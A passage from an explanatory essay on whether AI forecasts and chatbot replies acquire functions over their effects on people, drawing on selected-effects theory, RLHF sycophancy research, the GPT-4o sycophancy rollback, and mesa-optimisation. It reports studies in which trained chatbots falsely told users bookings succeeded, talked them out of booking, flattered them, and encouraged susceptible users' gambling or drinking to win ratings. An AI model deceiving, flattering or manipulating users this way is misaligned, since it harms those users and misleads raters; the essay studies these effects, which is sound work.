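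Suppose the developers have two checkpoints that differ only in how they treat banks like the journalist's. The first gives them a 0.4 probability of failure, and the second gives them 0. The developers test each checkpoint on 1,000 such banks, with real readers seeing the forecasts. About 400 banks fail under the first checkpoint, for an average Brier loss of 0.24. About 200 fail under the second, for an average loss of 0.20. The developers keep the second checkpoint because its loss is lower, even though it assigns zero probability to failures that do occur.

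They would not have chosen this checkpoint if both had been scored on the same set of these results. On the banks where 40% failed, always answering 0 has a loss of 0.40, against 0.24 for always answering 0.4. On the banks where 20% failed, the two answers tie at 0.20. The chosen checkpoint won only because fewer of its banks failed. On the strong theory, its low figures therefore have the function of keeping failures rare, as long as the two groups of banks and readers were alike to begin with. The later difference in failures does not make the comparison unfair, because it is the effect under selection.

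Some developers would be pleased with this outcome, because 200 banks survived that would otherwise have failed. But applied to 1,000 of the riskier banks, the same rule would select a checkpoint that returned 1 over one that returned 0.6, and about 800 banks would fail instead of 600. The rule selects checkpoints that make banks' outcomes predictable, and whether those banks end up safe depends on how risky they were at the start.

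Bengio and colleagues' ban on consequence-dependent signals would rule out this choice, and the developers would have to score both checkpoints on the same old banks.

#### Testing a challenger on the incumbent's outcomes

Comparing two candidates on the same outcomes can still be unfair if one of them influenced those outcomes. Suppose an oracle has been printing 0.9 under the bank-run rule, and 90% of the banks have had runs. The developers test a new version that returns 0.1. On these banks the old version has a loss of 0.09 and the new one 0.73, so the developers keep the old version. If the new version's answers had been printed instead, only 10% of the banks would have had runs, and the new version would have won by the same margin.

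Here an actual rival lost because of what the old version's answers had done. But the strong theory requires the two to compete in the same environment, and they did not, because the rival never had readers to influence. One such test therefore does not give the old version's answers the function of causing runs. The test favors whichever version came first, so it would also have favored an old version whose answers calmed readers.

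Many such tests could favour oracles that influence outcomes, even though no single test favours runs over calm. If a hundred newspapers each had their own oracle and a new challenger every year, oracles whose figures pull outcomes towards themselves would tend to survive. Oracles whose readers ignore them, or do the opposite of what they predict, would more often lose. If the newspapers that lost their oracles then copied the survivors, the answers could acquire the function of making themselves true.

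#### How strongly people react

All this requires people to change their behavior in response to predictions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment on this. Participants chose between taking one box and taking both in five consecutive rounds. After each round, they learned what an AI had predicted and what had happened. The predictions followed a fixed policy that did not depend on the participants, and the system never updated. Its accuracy rose significantly over the rounds when it always predicted that people would take both boxes, but stayed about the same when it always predicted one box.

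The AI's answers in that experiment could not have acquired a function from the participants' reactions, because nothing about the AI changed. But the paper warns that an observer who looked only at the results might conclude that the AI could predict people. A developer who kept this system over another because its accuracy was rising would be selecting for influence on people while believing they were selecting for skill.

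The size of such influences outside the laboratory is largely unknown. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how outcomes respond to a range of deployed models. Collecting one would require deploying many different models on people, which may be expensive or unethical, so researchers mostly simulate the responses. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) predicts that AI forecasts will become more influential as they approach the accuracy of the best human forecasters, and calls for research on self-fulfilling forecasts.

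### Retraining without forgetting the reader

A retrained oracle doesn't have to converge on whichever self-confirming answer it started near. In the bank-run example, 90% of the banks in its records have runs, so it learns that banks like these are dangerous. If each record also included the newspaper's printed figure, the oracle could in principle learn that runs are common after a printed 0.9 and rare after a printed 0.1. It would need examples of both, which it would lack if every newspaper printed the same figure.

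Bengio and colleagues allow the observed consequences of deployment to enter a larger dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records to explain, but not to affect the run that produced the predictor. Their predictor also forecasts the effects of its own answers, so the surrounding software can look for a figure that the predictor would still give after that figure was published. If there are several, the software chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can inspect, and if there are none, it can take the figure that comes closest.

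Under the bank-run rule, the software might choose 0.1 over 0.9 because fewer depositors would lose their savings. The published answer would then have the function of preventing a run, but that function would come from the people who wrote the criteria, not from training.

Another approach is to ask a question whose answer is less affected by the reaction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies forecasts conditional on a further variable. The bank oracle could give one chance of failure if depositors run and another if they stay. Printing the two figures might change how many depositors run, but it would change the figures' accuracy only if it also affected the bank in some other way. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that lenders predict default at each interest rate, but they point out that applicants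 may still change their behaviour to suit the model itself.

### How many rounds a function needs

The developers who compared two checkpoints made only one choice, but under the strong theory that can be enough to give an answer a function. Although natural selection usually works over many generations, the theory sets no minimum number of rounds, and one fair comparison can satisfy both of its conditions. Installing the chosen weights on many servers would also meet Millikan's requirement of copying.

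A single choice is more likely to be luck than a series of choices, however. With 1,000 banks for each checkpoint, the difference between 0.24 and 0.20 is quite clear, but with 50 banks for each, the checkpoint that returns 0 would win only about three times in four. If two checkpoints have the same effect on readers and one wins by chance, winning gives its answers no new function. An observer who saw only the result couldn't tell whether a checkpoint won by chance or because of its effect on readers, so repeated rounds are better evidence of what the selection was for, even if one round is enough for selection.

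One round also explains very little of what the oracle does. Both checkpoints had already learned from the archive how to read accounts and recognise this kind of bank, so the choice between them explains only why the oracle returns 0 for these banks and not 0.4. The answer can therefore have both functions, with matching responsible for most of its structure and the effect on readers for one adjustment.

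This limits how sophisticated an influence a few choices can produce. Picking the best of ten checkpoints can find an effect that one checkpoint in ten already has by accident, but it is very unlikely to find one that depends on a rare combination of figures for many different banks. Population-based training repeats the choice and varies the winners between rounds, so small advantages can accumulate, as in Arthur's combination lock example. An automated search with thousands of rounds is therefore probably a greater concern than one decision at release, though either can select for influence.

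A function acquired in one round of selection may also not last. Suppose the developers install the checkpoint that returns 0, then retrain it each year on the latest outcomes. Its answer moves to 0.2 after the first year, 0.3 after the second and 0.35 after the third. Within a few years the oracle is back near 0.4, and almost nothing remains of the adjustment that the developers had selected for its effect. If only recent selection counts, as Godfrey-Smith holds, keeping failures rare would stop being a function of the oracle's answers at about the same time. To preserve that function, the developers would have to keep choosing versions by what happened to the banks.

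## When answers are rewarded for their effects

So far the developers have scored the bank oracle only on whether banks failed, so effects on depositors counted only when the oracle's figures helped to cause a failure. Developers can also reward effects directly. Suppose a depositor asks a chatbot whether a certain bank is in danger and what to do. Developers might reward the chatbot for any of four events, each further from the answer than the one before: a rater marks the answer correct, the depositor gives it a thumbs-up, the depositor comes back the next day, or the depositor carries out the chatbot's plan and still has the savings.

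Developers mostly use reinforcement learning to reward answers for their effects, but they can also use it to select for accuracy alone, as recent work on forecasting shows.

### Reinforcement learning on settled questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. They later added 100,000 questions that a program had written. The model read each question and news headlines from before a chosen date, then stated a probability q that the answer would be yes. Its reward was −(q − y)², the Brier loss with its sign reversed, where y was 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. On 1,265 later questions, a combination of seven forecasts had a Brier loss of 0.190 (lower is better), against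 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 model and 0.151 for the market's own prices.

The training questions had all been settled before the model gave any forecast, so the influence term is zero. The same method that would push the figure for the journalist's bank to 0 if readers reacted to it pushes the figure to the actual failure rate when nobody can react. On the strong theory, these forecasts have the function of matching outcomes, as do the forecasts of an oracle that learned by ordinary gradient steps.

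In the larger training runs, an automatic scorer also scored the text around the forecast. It deducted reward for gibberish or a missing explanation, and could add some for a good explanation. The explanations therefore have the function of earning reward from the scorer, regardless of how the event turned out.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model gather its own evidence. For each of 2,113 settled questions, it could search the web up to three times, while filters removed anything published after the forecast date. Calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.185 to 0.128 on 265 new questions. The Brier loss was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 but slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering one half. Even so, the forecasts may have the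 function of matching what happens.

The searches in this experiment bring pages to the model, and this effect influences the reward. A search therefore has the function of fetching evidence that improves the forecast. So training can select one of a system's outputs for its effects and another only for accuracy. Without the filters, the best-rewarded search would presumably be one that found a report of the outcome.

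Rewards for accuracy can also define accuracy differently. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 52,000 questions drawn from news reports, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The model had to give a name and its confidence in that name, and it was rewarded for accuracy rather than for the forecast's effects on people. With a reward based on the Brier loss alone, a correct name at a confidence of 0.1 earned only 0.19, and the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding one point for every correct name reduced the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

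A small language model decided whether each name matched the recorded answer. Chandak and colleagues found its decisions at least 95% accurate, but wording that misled it would have earned the same reward as a correct name. There is little opportunity to mislead a judge that has an answer key. There would be more if the judge had no key, or if the questions were still open. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes FutureWorld, a system that forecasts open questions and is rewarded once they are settled. The target of such a forecast is fixed only if the forecast does not influence the event.

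### Supervised learning on chosen answers

Supervised learning can select for effects if developers choose the training examples by their effects. Suppose a chatbot urges 10 out of 100 worried depositors to withdraw their money and urges the other 90 to stay calm. Depositors give a thumbs-up to 80% of the replies that urge withdrawal and 20% of the calming ones. The developers keep the 8 withdrawal replies and 18 calming replies that got a thumbs-up, and fine-tune the chatbot to reproduce them. If it copies this mixture exactly, it will urge withdrawal 31% of the time. The share rises to 64% after a second round and 88% after a third, because each round multiplies the odds of urging withdrawal by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

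Every loss in this process measures only how well the chatbot matches a fixed text. But each text was included in the training set because a depositor liked it, and rival replies that depositors didn't like were left out. On the strong theory, urging withdrawal has therefore acquired the function of winning approval. Unlike the mimic of the bank's customer service system, this chatbot did not need to copy a system already shaped by reinforcement learning.

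In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned a model on the conversations that simulated users had rated highest. The results resembled those of their main method, which also learned from the lowest-rated conversations, but training on only the highest-rated ones was slower and less reliable.

A method designed to learn from preferences between answers can also select for accuracy. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) uses one such method, direct preference optimisation. The model produced its own forecasts for 9,800 settled questions, and the training favoured those that had come closer to what happened. If people had instead ranked the same forecasts by how convincing they were, the algorithm could have stayed the same, but the forecasts would have had a different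 function.

### Being right and seeming right

Developers often have no recorded answer to compare a reply with, so they ask a person whether the reply is correct and base the reward on that person's rating. They intend the rating to measure accuracy, but it depends on what the rater believes after reading the reply. Training therefore reinforces replies that led the rater to believe they were accurate.

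One way to answer 100 questions about banks could be to give figures that the rater can check, and another could be to make a confident case without figures.

| Out of 100 replies | With figures to check | Confident, without figures |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 70 |
| Right and marked correct | 70 | 68 |
| Wrong but marked correct | 4 | 18 |
| All marked correct | 74 | 86 |

Scoring against records would favour the replies with figures by 80 to 70, but the rater's marks favour the confident replies by 86 to 74. Some correct replies with figures lose marks because the rater checks them incorrectly, while wrong ones lose marks because the figures expose the mistake.

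On the strong theory, the confident style then has the function of making the rater believe the reply. Its function is not to deceive, even though its advantage comes entirely from wrong replies, where it gains 14 marks, while it loses 2 on right ones. A style that gained 12 marks by making correct replies clearer would have done equally well, because the reward depends on whether the rater believes the reply and not on whether the reply is true. The style was therefore selected for producing belief, and the false beliefs were a side effect.

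Bengio and colleagues describe training on human feedback as explicitly rewarding outputs for their effects on evaluators' preferences. This is true even when the rater is careful, because a mark is always a reaction to the answer. But if the rater checked every reply against the bank's accounts and made no mistakes, the marks would be 80 and 70, the same as the records would give. The replies would still affect the marks through the rater's belief, but Millikan's Normal explanation of how earlier replies had produced that belief would include the fact that they were right. For the confident replies in the table, the explanation would include their tone.

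In ordinary conversation, hearers who are misled too often stop believing what they are told. Rating lacks this safeguard, because a rater who marks a reply and moves on never acts on what it said and so has no occasion to find out that it was false. The reward therefore depends on the facts only when raters check the replies.

There is some evidence that this happens with real raters. Williams and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions.

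### How a small preference grows

Raters cannot read every reply produced in training, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two replies a rater would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Most rewarded replies therefore have no effect on any rater. The effects of earlier replies on raters still explain the scores, much as customers' reactions explained the records that the mimic learned from. But training reinforces replies that score highly, so if the reward model predicts raters' preferences wrongly, training reinforces replies that fit the wrong predictions.

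Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a preference among raters spreads to a model's behaviour. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's belief even though it is false. In the standard idealisation, training changes how often a model gives each reply according to

new share ∝ old share × e^(βr)

where r is the reward and β sets how hard the training pursues reward instead of staying close to the original model.

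Suppose a depositor wrongly believes that insurance covers all their savings. The original model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the depositor 80% of the time. Raters comparing the two kinds of reply prefer agreement 55% of the time. A common type of reward model turns this preference into a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The trained model will agree 23% of the time with β = 1, 41% with β = 5, and 65% with β = 10. If raters had instead preferred correction 55% of the time, training with β = 5 would have reduced agreement to 8%. If the original model had never agreed, this training could not have made it start.

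Shapira and colleagues measured how often publicly available reward models score agreement higher when a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that did not. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others, even though this procedure does not change the model's weights.

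It is less clear whether human raters favour agreement as such. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable the replies were in three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries.

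A gap like this does not show selection for agreement. When a user's factual claim was correct, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but a reply that agrees with a correct claim is also accurate, so raters who cared only about accuracy would have produced a gap too. In Sober's terms, there could be selection of agreement without selection for it.

Mistaken claims show whether raters are rewarding agreement or accuracy. When the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, raters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but favored the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Human feedback therefore rewards flattery only in some datasets and on some subjects. A model trained on mostly correct claims might also learn a general habit of agreeing that the raters never intended to reward.

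### A user's approval

A user may give a thumbs-up out of gratitude or amusement, or because the answer endorsed their plan, without judging whether the answer is correct. If training rewards the thumbs-up, the answer's function is to get one, and being correct is one of several ways to do that.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

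Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between replies and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. OpenAI had therefore rewarded the model for its effects on people during training and then chosen which version to release by its effects on people, and both steps favoured the same kind of answer.

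This account is good evidence that users' approval partly explains why the new version answered as it did. It does not show how much of the flattery came from the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The most useful further evidence would be a comparison with a version trained the same way but without that reward.

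OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release. The withdrawal was also selection by effects, since OpenAI restored the older version because its answers had not affected people in this way. Approval was therefore not the only effect that influenced which version stayed in use.

Williams and colleagues could isolate the effect of rewarding approval because they controlled the whole process. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. They then trained the model to favour the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations over the worst-rated sixteenth.

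In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book tickets, but the booking tool always failed and the users could not see this. They gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error. After training, it often told them that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false confirmations stopped, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The two behaviours have little in common except that both avoid a bad rating. Knowing what the training had selected for might have allowed someone to predict the second from the first, but knowing only that the chatbot was for booking tickets would not have.

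In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as gambling or drinking, and only 2% of them would reward a reply that encouraged the habit. Training produced a chatbot that encouraged these susceptible users, whom it could recognise from their descriptions, and gave the others sensible advice. The chatbot's function here is relational, because it has to produce whatever reply the particular user will approve of. The trained models scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, perhaps because few test questions resembled what a susceptible user would write.

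The use of simulated users is a serious limitation of these experiments. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they concede that a booking tool would not fail every time. The results show what selection for approval can produce from a fairly harmless model, but not how often this would happen with real users.

### Coming back

A company may care more about whether people keep using its product than about how they rate it. Suppose one chatbot settles a depositor's question so well that the depositor has no reason to ask again, while another leaves the depositor slightly uneasy and wanting a new figure every morning. The first may get the better rating, but selection by return visits favours the second. Its answers would then have the function of bringing the depositor back, which they would do by causing unease.

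Flattery seems to raise both people's ratings of a chatbot's answers and their willingness to use it again. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who received endorsement gave about 25% higher ratings of how right they had been, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They were also 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Across the experiments, people rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality.

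The experiments measured what people said they would do, not what they did. They also did not include a neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from a dislike of disapproval. They show that endorsement has effects a company could select for, which is evidence for Wright's clause (b), but they provide no evidence for clause (a) because they cannot show that anybody selected for those effects.

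Even if a company did select by ratings or return visits, not every effect in the experiments would become a function. A heart pumps, which circulates the blood, which brings oxygen to the tissues, and each step helps to explain why there are hearts. If people come back because the chatbot has convinced them that they were right, then convincing them is likewise a function of the answer. The reluctance to apologise looks more like the heart's thumping, which is a side effect. It follows from the same conviction, but nothing suggests that it brings people back. If people come back only because they enjoy praise, the conviction would be a side effect too. One could test this by praising people without changing their view of the conflict and seeing whether they still return.

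Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 widely used models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They suggest that training for immediate satisfaction has probably contributed to this. That is plausible, but sycophancy alone is weak evidence about what selected for it, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues increased it without using any user's approval.

In one experiment, a language model graded a small model's replies against written criteria. Some criteria stressed 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophantic replies. These criteria led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played the values down. The replies had the function of satisfying the criteria, and no user had ever seen the replies. In another experiment, placing a description of the user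 before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models, with no further training. This increase appeared while the models were in use, so selection did not produce it directly, though selection may have produced the disposition behind it.

### A plan that works

The most distant reward depends on what happens after somebody acts on the answer. This kind of reward can avoid some of the problems with rewarding approval. If the booking chatbot had been rewarded only when a valid ticket existed, a false confirmation would have earned nothing. Developers often reward a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. Each program then has the function of passing the tests, an effect on a computer that doesn't depend on whether anybody finds the program convincing.

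Persuasion again affects the reward when a person has to carry out the plan. Suppose the chatbot can advise worried depositors to split their savings between two banks or to move everything to one larger bank. Splitting the savings keeps them safe in 90% of cases, but it takes so much paperwork that only half of the depositors do it. Moving everything keeps the savings safe in 70% of cases, and 80% of depositors do it. If training rewards only plans that people carry out successfully, advice to split earns the reward 45 times in 100 and advice to move earns it 56 times. Training will favour the worse plan because it is easier to get people to follow it.

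The advice then has the function of getting depositors to move their money as well as the function of keeping it safe. Moving the money is a step toward keeping it safe, and an answer could do better at either. A chatbot that kept recommending the split but made the paperwork sound trivial, so that 70% of depositors went through with it, would succeed 63 times in 100. The exaggeration would then have been selected for what it made people do, and most of those people would have been better off for it.

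Williams and colleagues built a case in which the result was worse for the user. Simulated users asked whether they should try something risky, such as online gambling or skipping their medication, and then decided what to do. Those who took the risk had a good experience at first and gave the chatbot better ratings in the rest of the conversation. Training led the chatbot to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the risk much more often. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern of rewards is unrealistic, but it shows that an answer can be rewarded because of an action that the user would not otherwise have taken. It also shows that what counts as success depends on when it is measured, since a rating given a year later might have favoured the opposite advice.

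Developers could try to remove the effect of persuasion by counting only the depositors who followed the plan. Splitting would then score 90% and moving 70%. However, the chatbot could still raise its score by discouraging depositors whose savings would be hard to protect, since those who give up are no longer counted. A predictor trained on the results of old plans would avoid this problem. It could return 0.9 for splitting and 0.7 for moving, and the number of depositors who chose each plan would not affect its training.

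## Whether having a function over effects means aiming at them

A chatbot's advice can have the function of getting depositors to move their money even if nothing in the chatbot is trying to make that happen. Wright separated functions from goals using the example of some freshwater plankton, which change their depth during the day. The goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, as an experimenter can show by moving a lamp. But its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Oxygen in a lake normally varies with sunlight, so plankton that followed the light also got the oxygen they needed.

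The plankton would presumably follow a lamp's light even into water with too little oxygen. Someone who knew only the behaviour's function would predict the opposite.

A heart has the function of pumping blood but does not have a goal, since it does not look for another route when an artery is blocked. People, on the other hand, have many goals that natural selection never favoured, such as a life without children. On Millikan's theory, the intention behind such a choice has a derived function, but nobody could have inferred the choice from what selection favoured in the person's ancestors.

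### Butlin's account of goals

Butlin has a theory of which histories give a system goals as well as functions. It starts from Dretske's theory, on which a rat acts when it presses a lever because learning gave an internal state control over that movement. Without the learning requirement, a thermostat would act too, since it has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating.

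Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are still too easy to meet, because the image classifier AlexNet meets them but doesn't pursue anything. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, much as a heart has the function of pumping.

AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and the label tells the training program what the right answer was. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right output, and each output affects the situation that the system faces next. To do well, the system has to learn how to reach situations in which it can earn more. Butlin therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if

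- it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning, and
- this process responds to information about how outputs affect later inputs, and has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

Butlin calls this the instrumental view, because an agent produces outputs for what they make possible later. On this view, all agents have goals and nothing else does.

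Q-learning meets the second condition without any planning. The system keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward to expect from each action in each situation. After an action, it moves the estimate for that action towards

R + γQ′

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q′ is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is the weight given to later rewards.

Take the bank's customer service system again, but suppose that stating the bank's risk earns 0.2 at once and ends the conversation, while explaining deposit insurance earns nothing until the system answers the calmer question that follows, which earns 1. Let all estimates start at 0, let later rewards count in full (γ = 1), and let each update move an estimate halfway to its target. After three conversations that open with insurance, the estimates are:

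| Conversation | Explaining insurance | Answering the calmer question |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The estimate for stating the risk cannot rise above 0.2, so explaining insurance looks better from the second conversation onwards. Credit for the final reward has passed back to the opening that made it possible.

Other methods reach the same result differently. Monte Carlo control averages the total reward that followed each action, without recording which situations the action led to. R-Max learns what each action leads to and calculates several steps ahead before choosing. Butlin counts systems trained in any of these ways as agents, because the results of their past actions have shaped what they do.

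The learning requirement excludes a robot programmed to get through a particular maze, even though it makes each turn because of where it leads. A pre-trained language model has learned, but its predictions during training never changed the text it received next. Butlin also excludes translation programs that compare several complete sentences before printing one, because they look ahead to find the most likely sentence, not to influence their later inputs.

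On Butlin's theory, an agent remains an agent after its developers stop training it, because its outputs still come from the right kind of learning. Butlin denies that a mimic of an agent is an agent, because the mimic's outputs don't come from that kind of learning. So Butlin's theory, like Millikan's, can classify two networks with identical weights differently.

### When each choice stands alone

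A multi-armed bandit problem is a test case for whether outcome-dependent selection is enough for a system to have goals. The system repeatedly chooses among several outputs with uncertain rewards and has to learn which brings the most reward. Its choice does not affect the situation it faces next. Butlin holds that systems for solving these problems are not generally agents, because they do not have to exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs.

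A bank oracle whose developers reward each trial answer by its realised score is in a similar position. On the strong theory, its answers for banks like the journalist's have the function of keeping failures rare. But on Butlin's view, the oracle has no goals if its answer about one bank has no effect on the next bank. There is even less reason to attribute goals if developers choose between two finished checkpoints by what happened to the banks, because neither checkpoint learned from the results. Selection that depends on outcomes can therefore give answers a function over effects without giving the system an aim.

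Butlin's verdict is less obvious for bandit learners than for AlexNet. A bandit learner has to try outputs and learn from what follows, whereas AlexNet's training supplies the correct label. Dretske's rat resembles a bandit learner if all it has learned is that pressing the lever brings food, and many people would say the rat aims to get the food. One could reply that real rats also learn to do one thing to make another possible, and that this separates agents from simpler learners.

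Wherever we draw the line, it marks a difference in what training encourages. Training gives a bandit learner no incentive to answer worse about one bank in order to do better on the next, but it may give a Q-learner one. This difference is not perfectly reliable, because some of the Q-learners that Krueger and colleagues tested gave up immediate reward and so did better in later rounds, even though the algorithm was set to ignore later rewards.

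For chatbots, the answer also depends on what counts as an output. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for each reply separately. If the output is a whole reply, this is a bandit problem. But the chatbot writes the reply one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so training can favour an opening phrase because it leads to a well-rewarded ending. Butlin says a language model could produce outputs for the sake of later ones only if its training let outputs affect later inputs and gave it a way to evaluate sequences. Rewarding whole replies seems to meet both conditions.

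*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that all verdicts about agency depend on choices like this. We must decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to treat as causes, what counts as pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting. Without a standard for goals, even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°. Behaviour alone cannot supply the standard, because any behaviour is consistent with a system that gets zero reward whatever it does.

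Etiological theorists' standard is what the system's history selected. Abel and colleagues could reply that looking to history is itself a choice. It is, but it isn't an arbitrary one if we want to explain how the system came to give its answers. The problem of boundaries is harder to avoid, because the words and the replies have the same history.

If we count words and searches as outputs, having goals in Butlin's sense is largely independent of having functions that concern people:

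| | Effects on people helped to select the outputs | Effects on people did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning used effects on later inputs** | Chatbot rewarded when long conversations bring a depositor back | Forecaster that learned to search the web before answering settled questions |
| **Learning did not use them** | Oracle rewarded by realised score, one bank at a time | Oracle trained on archived banks |

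A forecaster that searches the web may well be an agent, because its searches change what it reads next and training rewards the searches that help. But it pursues a forecast that matches an event already settled, so its agency gives it no reason to influence readers.

#### Looking ahead

*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023) allows for several forms of agency. Systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal form. Those that use a model of their environment to search forward through possible actions can do something more, which Butlin thinks we may reasonably call acting for reasons. R-Max searches forward in this way, while Q-learning only passes credit back to earlier actions. A chatbot that predicted how a depositor would respond to each possible reply, and chose the reply with the best predicted result, would therefore have a stronger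 claim to be aiming at that result than one that had merely learned that reassurance is rewarded.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even a system without a model of its environment can have intent, although people usually associate intent with planning and an understanding of causes. This matters in practice because some harms, such as deception, are defined partly by intent. If intent required forward search, a chatbot that had learned step by step to mislead customers could not, strictly speaking, deceive them, though they would be no better off.

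### A search inside the network

Could a model selected only for accuracy contain a process that pursues effects? *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself does not search. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well by a standard represented inside it.

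This definition concerns the system's internal structure, whereas Butlin's concerns its history. A network identical to a trained optimiser would be an optimiser too, even if it had arisen by chance.

Training is an optimiser, since it searches for weights with a low loss. It might produce a network that also searches, because searching is a good way to do the task. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the loss. In their example, developers reward a system for reaching the doors in a set of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. The system might learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system that looks for red things would skilfully find the wrong targets.

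Training on archived banks leaves a similar ambiguity. Suppose the oracle contains a search guided by the standard "make the figure agree with what happens to the bank". During training, the search can improve the agreement only by fitting the figure to the outcome. Once a newspaper prints the figures, a sufficiently capable search might also improve it by choosing a figure that makes the outcome more predictable. A different standard, "report the chance of failure as it would be if nobody read the figure", would have given the same answers on every archived bank, so training does not directly favor either one.

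This doesn't contradict the argument from fixed targets. No earlier answer lowered its loss by causing a run, so causing runs is not the answers' function, even if the search causes them after deployment. In Sober's terms, there was selection for matching, which brought with it selection of a standard that could also lead to runs. Selected-effects theorists would call the resulting pursuit of runs a by-product, or a malfunction if a fault had corrupted the search. If the search works as it did in training, but with readers it never had before, it fails to perform its function but does not malfunction, like the coffee machine with no coffee in it.

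Neither label makes the pursuit less likely. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, once training is over, a mesa-optimiser's own standard determines what it does, and the loss no longer affects it. They compare this to natural selection, but warn that the analogy won't hold up under intense scrutiny. Selection for reproduction produced human brains, which search through plans by their own standards and sometimes choose not to have children.

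The analogy shows that a selected system can have goals that differ from what selection favoured, but not that a bank oracle is likely to have any. The process that produced human brains rewarded acting on the world at every stage. An oracle trained on archived records had no chance to practise influencing anyone, so any skill at doing so would have to come from what it learned in order to predict.

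### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Bengio and colleagues try to bound this possibility without settling whether a predictor contains an inner optimiser. They classify predictors by what would happen if people deployed them behind a guardrail, software that compares the predictor's estimates of harm with and without an answer, as in the toxin example. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it this way would still raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a limit the designers set.

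They then group predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let r be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let c be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. Then, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ c × r

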